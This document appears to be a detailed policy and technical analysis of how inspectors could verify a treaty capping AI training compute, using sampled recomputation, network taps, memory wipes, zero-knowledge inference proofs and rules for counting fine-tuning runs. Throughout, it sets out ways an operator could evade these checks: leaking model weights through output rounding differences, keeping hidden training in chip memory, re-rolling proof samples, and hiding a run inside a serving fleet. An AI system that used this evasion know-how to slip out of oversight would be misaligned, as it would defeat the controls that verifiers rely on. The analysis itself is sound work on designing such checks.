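Technical faults could be a serious problem. If software bugs or memory errors caused one honest calculation in 10,000 not to match, a verifier that checked 3,200 records a day would see about 117 false mismatches a year. Cankaya argues that the two sides must measure such faults before the system is used and agree on how to investigate a mismatch. Otherwise a party caught cheating could always blame a malfunction, or the verifier could treat every malfunction as cheating.

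### How many samples are enough?

Suppose a share *f* of the records is false and the verifier picks *n* of them at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on an honest record, so the chance that all *n* are honest is (1 − *f*)^n. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)^n

If one record in a thousand is false, a random sample of 3,200 records has a 96% chance of including at least one false record. The total number of records makes almost no difference, so a large fleet needs about as many samples as a small one to detect the same share of false records.

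If the operator falsified the records for a forbidden run's chip-hours, and the verifier sampled every chip-hour with equal probability, the verifier would need the following number of samples.

| Size of hidden run (FLOP) | Share of the year's chip-hours | Samples needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.4% | 750 |
| 10^25 | 4% | 75 |
| 10^26 | 40% | 6 |

That is only about two samples a day, even for the smallest run. At this rate, the verifier would expect to sample the 10^24 run three times, no matter how the operator spread it across the fleet.

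Recomputation would also take little compute. A coding agent's request might contain 140,000 tokens, so 3,200 requests would contain about 450 million. At 1,000 tokens per second per chip, recomputing them would take 124 chip-hours, compared with the 480,000 that the fleet provides in a day. The sealed facility would need very few chips even if it ran at a tenth of the normal speed.

These figures assume that hidden training leaves false records. If the operator served requests honestly and trained a model in the remaining chip time, every sampled answer would match, so inspectors need an account of the chips' time as well as recomputation. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests basing that account on how long the sampled requests take when inspectors rerun them, and recommends that it cover more than 95% of the computation. In the example fleet, the other 5% would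 be 1,000 chips, enough to complete a 10^24 run in 29 days.

### Leaks in the answers

A model trained secretly inside the cluster is of little use until the model or its answers can leave. The taps are supposed to prevent either from leaving, because every outgoing answer must match what the declared model would have produced.

An honest answer does not always match exactly. Chips round off numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the number of requests the chips are handling. Occasionally this changes which word the model chooses. If inspectors tolerate such differences, an operator could use them to pass information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could leak this way, compared with about 17 bits if nobody checked the answers.

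For a cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity, they calculate a leak of 40 megabits per second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. The example fleet produces far fewer tokens, 200 billion a day, and could leak about 2.5 gigabytes a day. At that rate, exporting a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B would take 324 days, and smaller models would take less time.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls for a leak below 0.01% of output traffic and puts current prototypes at about 1%. If the 0.01% limit applied to the 17 bits each token could carry, the same model would need about 52 years.

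Better software could bring the leak close to that target. Cankaya and colleagues report that many serving programs already give identical results when the hardware, software and number of simultaneous requests stay the same. DeepSeek has published software that keeps results identical even when the number of requests changes, apparently with little loss of speed. An agreement could require the operator to use such software, which seems a modest burden and would also prevent many false mismatches.

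### Did the program serve users or train a model?

A matching output shows that the operator ran the declared program, but that program could have been training a model rather than running a chatbot. Given the same weights, text and settings, a training step produces the same new weights every time, so inspectors could repeat it and get a match.

The simplest solution is for inspectors to read the program and approve it in advance. But a developer may regard its code as a trade secret, and an operator could write code that is hard to understand. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a test that doesn't require the verifier to see confidential information. The idea is that serving consists of many small, separate jobs. Inspectors must be able to reproduce each output from:

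- weights that the operator fixed in advance
- a small input
- a limited amount of computation.

The paper calls this property compartmentalization. It argues that inference naturally has it and that frontier training cannot have it, even with algorithms designed to evade the test.

The table shows this difference for Llama 3.1-405B by comparing a single very long request with a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP. It assumes two bytes per token and uses the rules of thumb for computation.

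| | Request of one million tokens | Training run of 10^24 FLOP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text going in | 2 MB | 0.8 TB | 400,000 |
| Computation | 8 × 10^17 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 million |

An operator could not pass by dividing the run into steps of at most a million tokens of text each. The text would fit within the limit, and each step would take only about three times the computation of the request. But each step also needs the updated weights from the previous step and the optimizer's running averages, none of which are in the fixed weights. For this model, that data comes to 4.9 terabytes, more than two million times the size of the request. Sending it as input would exceed the input limit, and recomputing it from the original weights would mean repeating all the earlier steps, which would exceed the computation limit. The argument is strong because it does not depend on how the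 training program works.

The gap is narrower for services that accept video. If the input limit had to be 100 megabytes, the training state would still be about 49,000 times the limit, rather than two million times. The gap is also narrower for small adapters. An adapter with ten million weights needs only about 120 megabytes of training state, which is barely over the video limit, but training one that small would normally be lawful.

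A more serious difficulty is that the test examines only data that leave a group of chips. Taps between groups would detect the updates exchanged in a run that needed many groups, but a run of 10^24 FLOP can fit inside a single group of 128 chips. If the new weights stayed in that group's memory, inspectors would have no output to test. The state could then withdraw from the agreement and start using the model. The paper's argument therefore seems more convincing for a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, which a single group could not reach in any useful time.

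The operator also must not be able to replace the fixed weights at will, because each replacement could bring in the results of training done elsewhere. Generating rollouts and synthetic data is inference, so it passes the test, and the operator could still use that output to train a model on other chips.

### Wiping the chips' memory

Regular memory wipes could prevent a hidden model from building up inside a group of chips. The verifier makes the operator fill the memory with new data, because it cannot rely on the operator to delete everything when asked. The chips generate this data from a number the verifier supplies, using a computation that takes some time. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows only a short time for the reply. A chip that had kept something else in its memory would have to generate the missing data again and would answer too late. After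 the test, the operator reloads the approved model.

The wipe has to be almost complete. A rack of 100 Nvidia B100s has about 19 terabytes of chip memory, so a hidden one-gigabyte model would occupy only 0.005% of it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping more than 99.99% of the memory every few minutes.

Current methods fall far short of this. In a first test by Amodo, the group that built the bandwidth limiter, wiping a full rack took about 24 hours and left roughly 110 terabytes untouched. Solid-state drives, which keep some of their storage hidden from the computer, caused most of the problem. The untouched storage could hold more than 20 complete checkpoints of Llama 3.1-405B, so the wipe would not have removed a hidden training run. Weekly wipes would also take each rack out of service one day in seven.

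Keeping the drives outside the racks would remove the hidden storage and might cut the time per wipe to about 43 minutes. Even then, a daily wipe would use up 3% of the fleet's capacity, and wiping every few minutes would be impossible. Daily wipes could still be useful against slow, hidden runs, since an operator would have to move terabytes of training state out of the rack and back each day.

An alternative is to keep spare memory full of the verifier's data and test it at random while the service runs. This would avoid the interruptions, but users' conversations constantly change how much memory is spare, and nobody has demonstrated a robust version.

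### Proofs instead of a sealed facility

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a calculation was correct without seeing the private data involved. The operator could use such proofs to show that a declared model produced a recorded answer, and inspectors would not need to rerun anything. Cankaya treats them as a possible replacement for the sealed facility once they are practical.

Until recently, methods for verifying inference were much too slow. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described existing methods as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. In November, researchers at Anthropic, EPFL, MIT and StarkWare released a prototype called FlashProve that is far faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI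 development as one possible use.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests of FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second. A request of 1,024 tokens needs a proof of about 19 megabytes, which takes 17 seconds to check. On average, proving an answer took 72 times as much chip time as producing it, and 94 times at the heaviest load.

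At that speed, proving all the trillion tokens that the example fleet handles in a day would take about 105,000 H100s, five times the size of the fleet. But a single H100 could prove a random sample of 3,200 requests of 1,024 tokens each in a little over eight hours. If each request had 140,000 tokens, the sample would take 47 H100s a full day at the same speed, though the speed might fall for such long texts. An overhead of 72 times is therefore acceptable when the operator has to prove only a few answers.

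FlashProve is still a prototype. The team has a computer-checked mathematical proof that the protocol works, but does not guarantee that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match. The customers who might use it already have the prompt and the reply, but a treaty verifier should not see either, so it would presumably need proofs that refer to the hashes from the taps.

Other researchers save time by proving only part of each calculation. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divide a model's work into chunks, commit to the numbers that pass between them, and then prove a few of the chunks. For Llama 2 70B, they took 21 minutes to prove the first and last of 163 chunks and three others chosen at random. A single false chunk elsewhere had only a 1.9% chance of being among those three, and it would take 160 separate checks to raise the chance to 95%. Anchuri, Campanelli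 and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, also accept less certainty, and cut the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds.

Lim and Yong's system works with whole numbers instead of the rounded decimals that chips normally use. They found that for a small model, TinyLlama, the two versions agreed on the next token only 85% of the time. A proof about the whole-number version is therefore weak evidence about an earlier answer from the ordinary version. For the proofs to be useful under a treaty, the service would have to run the whole-number version.

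The other problem is how to choose the sample. Some systems avoid an exchange of messages by calculating the choice from the operator's own commitments. The operator could then invent a false record, see which chunks the system would choose, and try again until the sample missed the false part. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds for GPT-2, a small older model. The random choice must therefore come from an outside source, after the operator has committed to a single record. The same rule applies to samples of hashes from network taps.

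### Could secure chips do the same job?

Some chips have a protected area that can sign a statement of which program they ran. If the verifier could trust that signature, it would not need to record traffic or repeat calculations. But trusting the signature means trusting the manufacturer, the factory and everyone who has handled the chip, and Cankaya doubts that rival states would ever do so. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to verify chip manufacturing that concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable state.

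Secure chips could still make cheating harder, because a cheat would have to forge the signature and also make the recorded traffic match. An agreement that relied on the signature alone would be much weaker.

### What changes when the model is public

Much of the complexity in these designs comes from the need to protect secret models. A company that has spent heavily on training does not want its weights in a building where a rival's computer is also running. If the state serves an open-weight model, the weights are not secret, and the verifier can download them.

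If a model's weights are public, the verifier can calculate their hash and require the operator to commit to exactly those weights. Operators often compress weights, for example from 16 bits to 8, which changes the hash. But if the operator declares the compression method, anyone can repeat it and get the same result. Much serving software is also public, and if the operator uses it unchanged, inspectors can read the program in advance. They then know that it performs inference and have less need for compartmentalization.

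Inspectors could also do some of the checking at home by using the national chatbot like any other customer and comparing its answers with those from their own copy of the model. This would involve no citizen's data. But the operator might recognise the test accounts, and as Baker and colleagues point out, tests of a public service cannot reveal what happens in non-public ones. These tests can only supplement random samples of the recorded traffic.

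Users' prompts are still private, so a state might ask to exempt its hospitals and ministries from sampling. This would be dangerous because if the exempt services accounted for a fifth of the example fleet, they would run on 4,000 chips, enough to finish a 10^24 run in a week. The sealed facility is therefore still necessary, though mainly to protect prompts and answers rather than weights. A state may also agree to it more readily, because a leak could no longer reveal the model itself.

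Private fine-tunes are also sensitive, since their weights may contain traces of medical records or official documents. The operator could commit to a LoRA adapter separately from the public model. The sealed facility would then combine the two and check the answers, while the verifier would learn only the adapter's hash and size. An adapter with 1% as many weights as the model is too small to be a complete new model.

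Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, so the public hash no longer helps. The sealed facility could confirm that the new weights produced the answers, but the operator might have trained those weights from scratch with the same architecture. To rule this out, inspectors have to check how the operator made the weights.

### Checking a declared fine-tuning run

*Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI* (Lui, 2026) describes checks on training as arguably more demanding than checks on inference alone, though they would allow some training to continue. For fine-tuning, the operator could keep a training transcript, which consists of the training data, code, settings and a series of checkpoints. The operator would commit to the data and code before training starts, and to each checkpoint when saving it.

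Inspectors would then pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. In the sealed facility, they would load the earlier checkpoint, repeat the training steps between the two and check whether the result matches the later one. The same formula gives the chance of catching a false segment.

The largest permitted fine-tuning job, 10^23 FLOP, takes about 70,000 chip-hours. If the operator divided it into 1,000 equal segments, each would take 70 chip-hours to repeat. Repeating 30 segments chosen at random would take 2,100 chip-hours, or 3% of the original job. If a tenth of all the segments were false, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. A sealed facility with 128 H100s could repeat the sample in about 16 hours.

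The main burden is storage, since 1,000 checkpoints of Llama 3.1-405B would take up 4.9 petabytes. If the operator saved only 100, they would need a tenth of the space, but each segment would be ten times as long, and repeating 30 of them would take about 30% of the original job's computation. The software must also give exactly repeatable results, because small rounding differences can grow from one training step to the next.

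A transcript can be correct in every segment and still be misleading. An operator could secretly train a model for months and then declare only a short, genuine fine-tuning run that started from the resulting model. To rule this out, Baker and colleagues propose also requiring that new models start from random weights, that the data be in a random order, and that the operator declare any earlier training.

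Open weights also make the verifier's job easier here. A declared fine-tune of a public model must start from the public weights, which inspectors could confirm with a single hash comparison. The transcript would then connect those weights to the final checkpoint, whose hash must match that of the model the state deploys. Inspectors could also calculate the size of the run without relying on the operator's figure. For Llama 3.1-405B, the limit of 10^23 FLOP corresponds to about 41 billion training tokens.

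The verifier would still have to account for the rest of the fleet, where the operator might be pretraining another model. It would also need to know where the data came from, because a prohibited model might have generated it.

The data may be too sensitive even for a sealed facility. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a way to prove each training step without revealing the data. The operator commits to a dataset and to a policy that sets which data the run may use, how much may come from each source, how the data is shuffled and how the optimizer works. Software then combines the proofs of each step into one proof of the whole run. A treaty could use such a policy to restrict a national fine-tune to approved collections of text.

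The Future of Life Institute has demonstrated a simpler approach, in which a security chip signs a record that ties a fine-tuned model to its training inputs. This requires much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but the verifier has to trust the chip.

Zero-knowledge proofs of full-scale training do not exist yet. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, expect that a proof of concept would take about three years and could add less than 10% to the cost of training. They estimate that specially designed chips would take six to ten years. If a treaty came into force before such proofs were ready, its inspectors would have to repeat random segments of the training.

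## When does permitted adaptation of an open model become a forbidden run?

Inspectors who can check a declared run's starting weights and count its operations still need a rule for deciding whether the run was lawful. National language-model projects would test such a rule, because some adapt a foreign open-weight model in a few days while others train a new model for months.

### What national projects do

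Singapore's SEA-LION project adapts open-weight models to Southeast Asian languages. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes its newest version, which the national programme AI Singapore built from two of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models. The smaller has 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active for each token, and the larger has 120 billion, with 12 billion active. The developers continued pretraining both models on 32 H200 chips, the smaller for 114 hours and the larger for 187. After further fine-tuning, the larger model's score on a test of Southeast Asian languages rose from 49.3 to 63.4.

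SEA-LION has also done much bigger runs. *OpenSeal* (2026) reports that a model in the previous series, based on Google's Gemma, was trained on about 500 billion tokens. The estimate below assumes this was the 27-billion-parameter version.

Switzerland trained its own model, Apertus, from random weights. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) reports that the 70-billion-parameter version took more than 6 million chip-hours over about three months, on up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200 chips. A GH200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so if the run averaged 30% of peak, it used about 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The training text filled 63 terabytes, which is nearly 16 trillion tokens if each token takes four bytes. The usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token then gives 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the first estimate.

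| Model | Starting weights | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Time on the example fleet | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4.8, smaller | Nemotron 3 | 3 billion | 150 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 | 6 minutes | No approval needed |
| SEA-LION v4.8, larger | Nemotron 3 | 12 billion | 33.5 billion | 2.4 × 10^21 | 5 minutes | No approval needed |
| SEA-LION v4 | Gemma | 27 billion | 500 billion | 8.1 × 10^22 | 2.8 hours | Approval needed |
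| Apertus | Random | 70 billion | 16 trillion | 6.6 × 10^24 | 9.5 days | Banned |

South Korea has larger ambitions. Its government launched a competition in June 2025 to build a domestic model that performs at least 95% as well as the world's leading ones (Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Three teams remained by August 2026, and the government planned to provide about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the rest of the year (Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). That many chips could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, even if a B200 were only as fast as an H100. The government also plans to start a separate 4.7 trillion won programme for frontier models in March 2027 (Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). A state would have to give up plans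 like these to join the draft agreement.

### Where the draft agreement draws the line

Continued pretraining could fall under either of the draft's limits. For models created before the agreement, the lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies, because Scher and colleagues count any further training of these models as "post-training", however much data it uses.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Starting from random weights | Starting from a model older than the agreement |
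|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | Banned |

The starting weights thus matter only between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. For example, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, and a state could do this with approval whether it starts from random weights or an existing model. Training it on one trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which the state could do from random weights but not from an existing model.

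An existing model already contains the results of its original training. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many are public. No agreement could stop people from using these public models, so the draft tries to prevent anyone from making them much better.

The line between pretraining and post-training is less clear for models created after the agreement. The draft describes pretraining as the first training of a model on large datasets, before any adaptation to a task or domain. If a developer pauses for a month and then continues training on a second general dataset, it could call this the rest of pretraining, which has a limit of 10^24 FLOP, while the verifier could call it post-training, which has a limit of 10^23 FLOP.

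The limit on adaptation also affects some languages more than others. A 70-billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 240 billion tokens, but how much text that is depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Nemotron's tokenizer produces about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did, so 240 billion of its tokens would hold only as much Khmer as 48 billion of the earlier one's. Cambodia would therefore reach the limit with far less text than a country whose language the tokenizer handles well. The draft lets its technical body exempt activities it considers safe, and adaptation to these languages seems a good candidate.

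### Why measurements cannot classify a run

Continued pretraining and pretraining from scratch often use the same software. Apertus was trained with a modified version of NVIDIA's Megatron, and the smaller SEA-LION model with a related NVIDIA program. *Mecellem Models* (2026), a Turkish project on legal language, used Megatron to continue pretraining Alibaba's Qwen3 models on up to 400 H100s connected by a fast InfiniBand network. It also trained other models from scratch. All these runs go through the same training steps, so a current probe, power meter or traffic counter would record the same kind of activity.

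These measurements also would not change when a run crossed a legal limit, because the chips would keep doing the same thing. The Turkish project's fastest stage processed 7.35 million tokens per second with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which is about 7.5 × 10^16 FLOP per second. At that speed, the run would pass 10^22 FLOP after a day and a half and 10^23 after 15 days.

The machines used do not distinguish permitted adaptation from a forbidden run either. The part of the Swiss supercomputer Alps that trained Apertus also handles fine-tuning. Staff can move machines from one use to another by changing labels in software, and they did this during the Apertus run to meet a release deadline. A verifier who relied on a declared "fine-tuning area" would need to know that its boundary was physical, not just set in software.

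A forbidden run differs from permitted adaptation in its size, length, starting weights and purpose. A verifier can estimate size from the number of chips and the hours they ran, but only if it also knows how efficiently they ran. At 40% of peak speed, the chips in the larger SEA-LION run would have performed 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP. The parameter and token counts imply only 2.4 × 10^21, or about 11% of peak speed. Inefficient software could therefore make an honest operator appear to have done three or four times as much training as it had. A dishonest operator could also blame inefficiency for chip-hours it had used for something else.

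Purpose is even harder to establish. The SEA-LION developers included mathematics, science, code and worked reasoning in their data, partly to keep the model from losing skills it already had. Inspectors would expect to find the same material in a project to build a more capable general model.

Adapting a model to a language can also change unrelated abilities. Japan's Swallow models were made by continuing the pretraining of Qwen3 with a focus on Japanese. *JOR-Bench* (2026) tested them on problems such as planning and scheduling. On one set of hard problems, the 32-billion-parameter Swallow model scored 16 percentage points higher than the original Qwen3 model in English and 26 points higher in Japanese, but its average score across all the sets was lower in both languages. A rule based on the operator's stated purpose would therefore not limit what the model learned.

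### Should the base model's compute count?

If an agreement counted all the compute behind a model, it would ban almost any adaptation of the best open-weight models. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so even a version with a small adapter would exceed a ceiling of 10^24. If the agreement ignored the original training and kept 10^24 as its only ceiling, a state could add about a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's original training compute in one run. The draft ignores the original training but sets a lower limit for adaptation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that experts disagree over whether compute thresholds should cover only pretraining or also later training and inference.

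Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the legal provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of a legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for models that EU law treats as a systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

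The European Commission confirms the one-third rule in its *General FAQ* and expects modifications to exceed it only in exceptional cases. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they set out how the Commission will apply the AI Act, which it has been able to enforce against providers of these models since August 2026.

The Commission chose a relative rule because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. A fixed limit of 10^23 FLOP allows about 2.1 trillion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model but only 41 billion for Llama 3.1-405B. A relative rule treats the two more equally, but it allows very large runs for heavily trained models.

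| Base model | Original training (FLOP) | One third of that | Draft agreement's limit as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 2.5% |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 6.6 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 0.3% |

In the last three rows, one third of the original training compute exceeds the draft's ceiling for a new model. Copying the European rule into a treaty would therefore defeat the ceiling, because a state could do a larger run starting from Llama than starting from scratch. The European Union can accept such a high threshold because crossing it brings legal duties rather than a ban.

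### How to add up a series of runs

The draft agreement sets limits for each training run, and its definitions include no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. The example fleet could complete about 2,500 runs of 10^23 FLOP in a year. Inspectors would have to approve each one, so they could refuse further runs when the total became too large. But runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, and ten of them on the same model could add up to nearly 10^23 FLOP.

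Such a series can arise without any attempt to evade a rule. *Mangosteen* (2025) describes a Thai model built on an 8-billion-parameter Singaporean model, SEA-LION, which was itself built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The Thai step used 47.4 billion tokens and 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP, which took about 36 hours on 64 H100s. *OpenSeal* gives 200 billion tokens for SEA-LION's training before version 4. If that figure applies to the SEA-LION model used here, the Singaporean step took 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Each step is below 10^22 FLOP, but together they come to 1.2 × 10^22, which would need approval if it were a single run.

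Scher and colleagues define a training run broadly enough to include "curriculum training", in which a model learns from a planned sequence of data, so a verifier could argue that a planned series of runs counts as one run. But the verifier would have to prove that there was a plan, and in the Thai case there probably was none.

A more reliable approach would be to attach the count to the weights. Each model would carry a running total of the training it had received since the agreement began:

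total for the new model = total for the model it started from + compute of the new run

The Thai team would then inherit 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP and know before starting that it needed approval. Two teams that separately adapted the same model would each inherit its total, but neither would have to count the other's work. The system would depend on developers in every country in the agreement publishing their totals, and on the verifier checking them.

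The European Commission already treats everything a provider does to its own model after pretraining as part of the same model, so the provider cannot reset the count by releasing a new version. The one-third rule applies to modifications by other companies. A treaty would need to go further and treat a whole state as one developer. Otherwise, a ministry could reset the count by passing a model to a state-owned company.

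A relative rule also has a problem with long series of modifications. Suppose each modifier used a third of the compute behind the latest version, not the first. Each step would multiply the total compute by 4/3, so eight steps would multiply it by about ten.

### Merged and imitated models

Developers sometimes merge models by averaging their weights. If ten teams each adapted the same model with 10^23 FLOP and then averaged the results, the merged model would draw on 10^24 FLOP of new training, though no single run had exceeded the limit. One chip could do the averaging in under a second, so no physical sensor would detect it.

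The merged model would probably be weaker than one from a single run of 10^24 FLOP, because no team could build on the others' training until the end. But teams that regularly averaged their weights and then kept training would be doing low-communication training, and it is not obvious how many rounds of averaging it would take for ten projects to count as one.

The Commission's guidelines deal with this by counting the compute used to train all the weights that went into the merged model. The running total described above could follow the same rule if it counted any shared ancestor only once.

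A model can also learn by imitating another, a technique called distillation. In the fine-tuning stage of SEA-LION v4.8, the model writes an answer, and training moves its prediction for each token toward that of a stronger "teacher" model. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data the developer discards, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

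Leaving out the teacher's training compute would be riskier in a treaty, because a state could secretly train a forbidden model and then have a small, permitted model imitate it. The permitted model would have a low compute total and public starting weights, but much of its ability would come from the forbidden one. Counting the teacher's compute would not solve this by itself, since the state would not declare the teacher. Inspectors would also have to ask which model had produced the training data and check that they could run that model themselves.

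### How accurate is the count?

Even an honest total depends on the counting method. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the right figure. The estimate for SEA-LION v4, 8.1 × 10^22 FLOP, is below the draft's limit for adaptation, but a figure 30% higher, 1.05 × 10^23, would be just above it. A treaty that accepted the same margin would need a rule for cases this close.

The agreement must also specify that only a model's active parameters count. Someone who used all 30 billion parameters of the smaller SEA-LION v4.8 model would get a total ten times too high and wrongly conclude that its developers had needed approval.

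The Commission and the draft agreement also treat number formats differently. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Under the draft agreement, the total is calculated both directly and as an equivalent number of 16-bit operations, and the higher figure is used. A developer could therefore correctly report different totals for the same run under the two systems.

### What weights reveal about ancestry

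South Korea's competition led to a public dispute over where a model's weights came from. The science ministry wanted domestic models, not fine-tuned versions of foreign ones, according to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*. Asia Business Daily reports that teams could use open-source tools but had to show that they had reset the weights and retrained them on their own data.

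In January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, even though its test scores were high enough for the next round. To turn images into a form its language model could process, Naver had used an encoder network from Alibaba's Qwen. In Naver's defence, SemiAnalysis points out that the encoders are separate neural networks. But the ministry required teams to train an independent model from scratch "end-to-end", and Naver accepted the decision (The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026)).

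The evidence came from comparing the two encoders' weights. Lee (2026), in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*, reports a cosine similarity of 99.51%. To calculate this, a tester lines up the two lists of weights, *a* and *b*, and works out:

similarity = sum of (*a* × *b*) ÷ √(sum of *a*² × sum of *b*²)

Identical lists score 100%. Two unrelated lists of a million random numbers typically score within about 0.1% of zero, so a score of 99.51% is overwhelming evidence of copying. But some kinds of parameter stay close to 1 in almost every model, so they match even between unrelated models. A fair test should therefore compare the large matrices that hold most of the weights.

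Asia Business Daily says that Naver used the weights without modification, but exact copies would have scored 100%. A score of 99.51% means that the two sets of weights differ by about 10% of their overall size. Rounding would cause a much smaller difference, so the encoder may have been trained further.

A low similarity score would be much weaker evidence that a model was new than a high score would be that it was adapted. Long training moves the weights away from their starting point, and a developer can rearrange a model's internal units without changing what it does, which would make a simple comparison of weights unreliable. The tester also needs a copy of the suspected parent model, and a state that had secretly trained one would not provide it.

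Similarity is also a poor measure of how much training a model has received since its release. How far the weights move depends partly on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, so a short run at a high rate could move them further than a long run at a low one. For SEA-LION v4.8, the maximum rate was three times as high for the smaller model as for the larger one.

A dishonest operator would hide different things under different rules. Under the draft agreement, a run of 4 × 10^23 FLOP is lawful only if it starts from random weights, so the operator would try to pass off an adapted model as a new one. Korea's test suits that case. Under an agreement that banned all new pretraining but allowed adaptation of any size, the operator would try to pass off a new model as an adapted one, and low similarity to the claimed parent would at least raise suspicion. If the agreement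 limits the size of an adaptation, high similarity does not show compliance, because a run can start from genuine public weights and still far exceed the limit.

### How a state could show where a run began

Inspectors can best establish a run's starting point before the run begins. For runs above 10^22 FLOP, the draft agreement requires the state to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors must be at the site and approve the run in writing, and the state must provide checkpoints on request. The inspectors could then check the starting weights' hash and repeat some of the logged training, including the first steps.

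The training loss in the first steps can also expose a run that really began from random weights. A model with random weights guesses about evenly among all possible tokens, so with 130,000 tokens its loss is roughly 11.8 (the natural logarithm of 130,000). A trained model usually starts far lower, even on fairly unfamiliar text. However, the starting loss cannot show which trained model the operator used.

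The verifier would also need a list of acceptable starting points. The draft's definition depends on when a model was created, which outsiders cannot tell from the weights. A state could train a forbidden model, publish it and claim it predated the agreement. To prevent this, the verifier could record the hashes of all public models on the day the agreement took effect, and require states to register those of any unpublished models by the same date. It could then treat any model missing from the list as new, and ask how the state had trained it.

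Models that are partly new would still cause disputes. A state that gave a model a better tokenizer for Khmer would have to add weights for the new tokens, and those weights would not come from any earlier model. The SEA-LION developers kept the original tokenizer partly to avoid such changes. An agreement would have to specify how much of a model its developers could replace before it counted as new. Korea's ministry decided that a model with even one borrowed component was not fully independent. If a treaty applied the same principle, a state could add a small public encoder to an otherwise new model and call the result an adaptation.

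## Could a forbidden run be spread thinly across a serving fleet?

An operator who expected inspectors to reject a run could try training slowly in the background of a national chatbot service. Five per cent of the example fleet is equivalent to 1,000 chips, which together perform 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second in training. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 29 days.

| Share of the fleet | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
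|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 145 days | 4 years | 40 years |
| 5% | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 20% | 7 days | 72 days | 2 years |

These times may be somewhat too short. In August 2026 the open research project Marin began training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, expected pretraining to take about three months. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) gives the planned compute as 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, on 11 Nvidia racks with about the same peak speed as 1,800 H100s, or 9% of the example fleet. These figures imply that Marin would run at roughly 20% of peak speed, half the rate used in the table. At that efficiency, the 29-day run would take about two months.

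### How long is a run worth waiting for?

Few developers would start an eight-year run, because a rival who began later with better chips and methods could overtake them. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth starting:

T = 1 ÷ (growth of hardware + growth of software + growth of spending)

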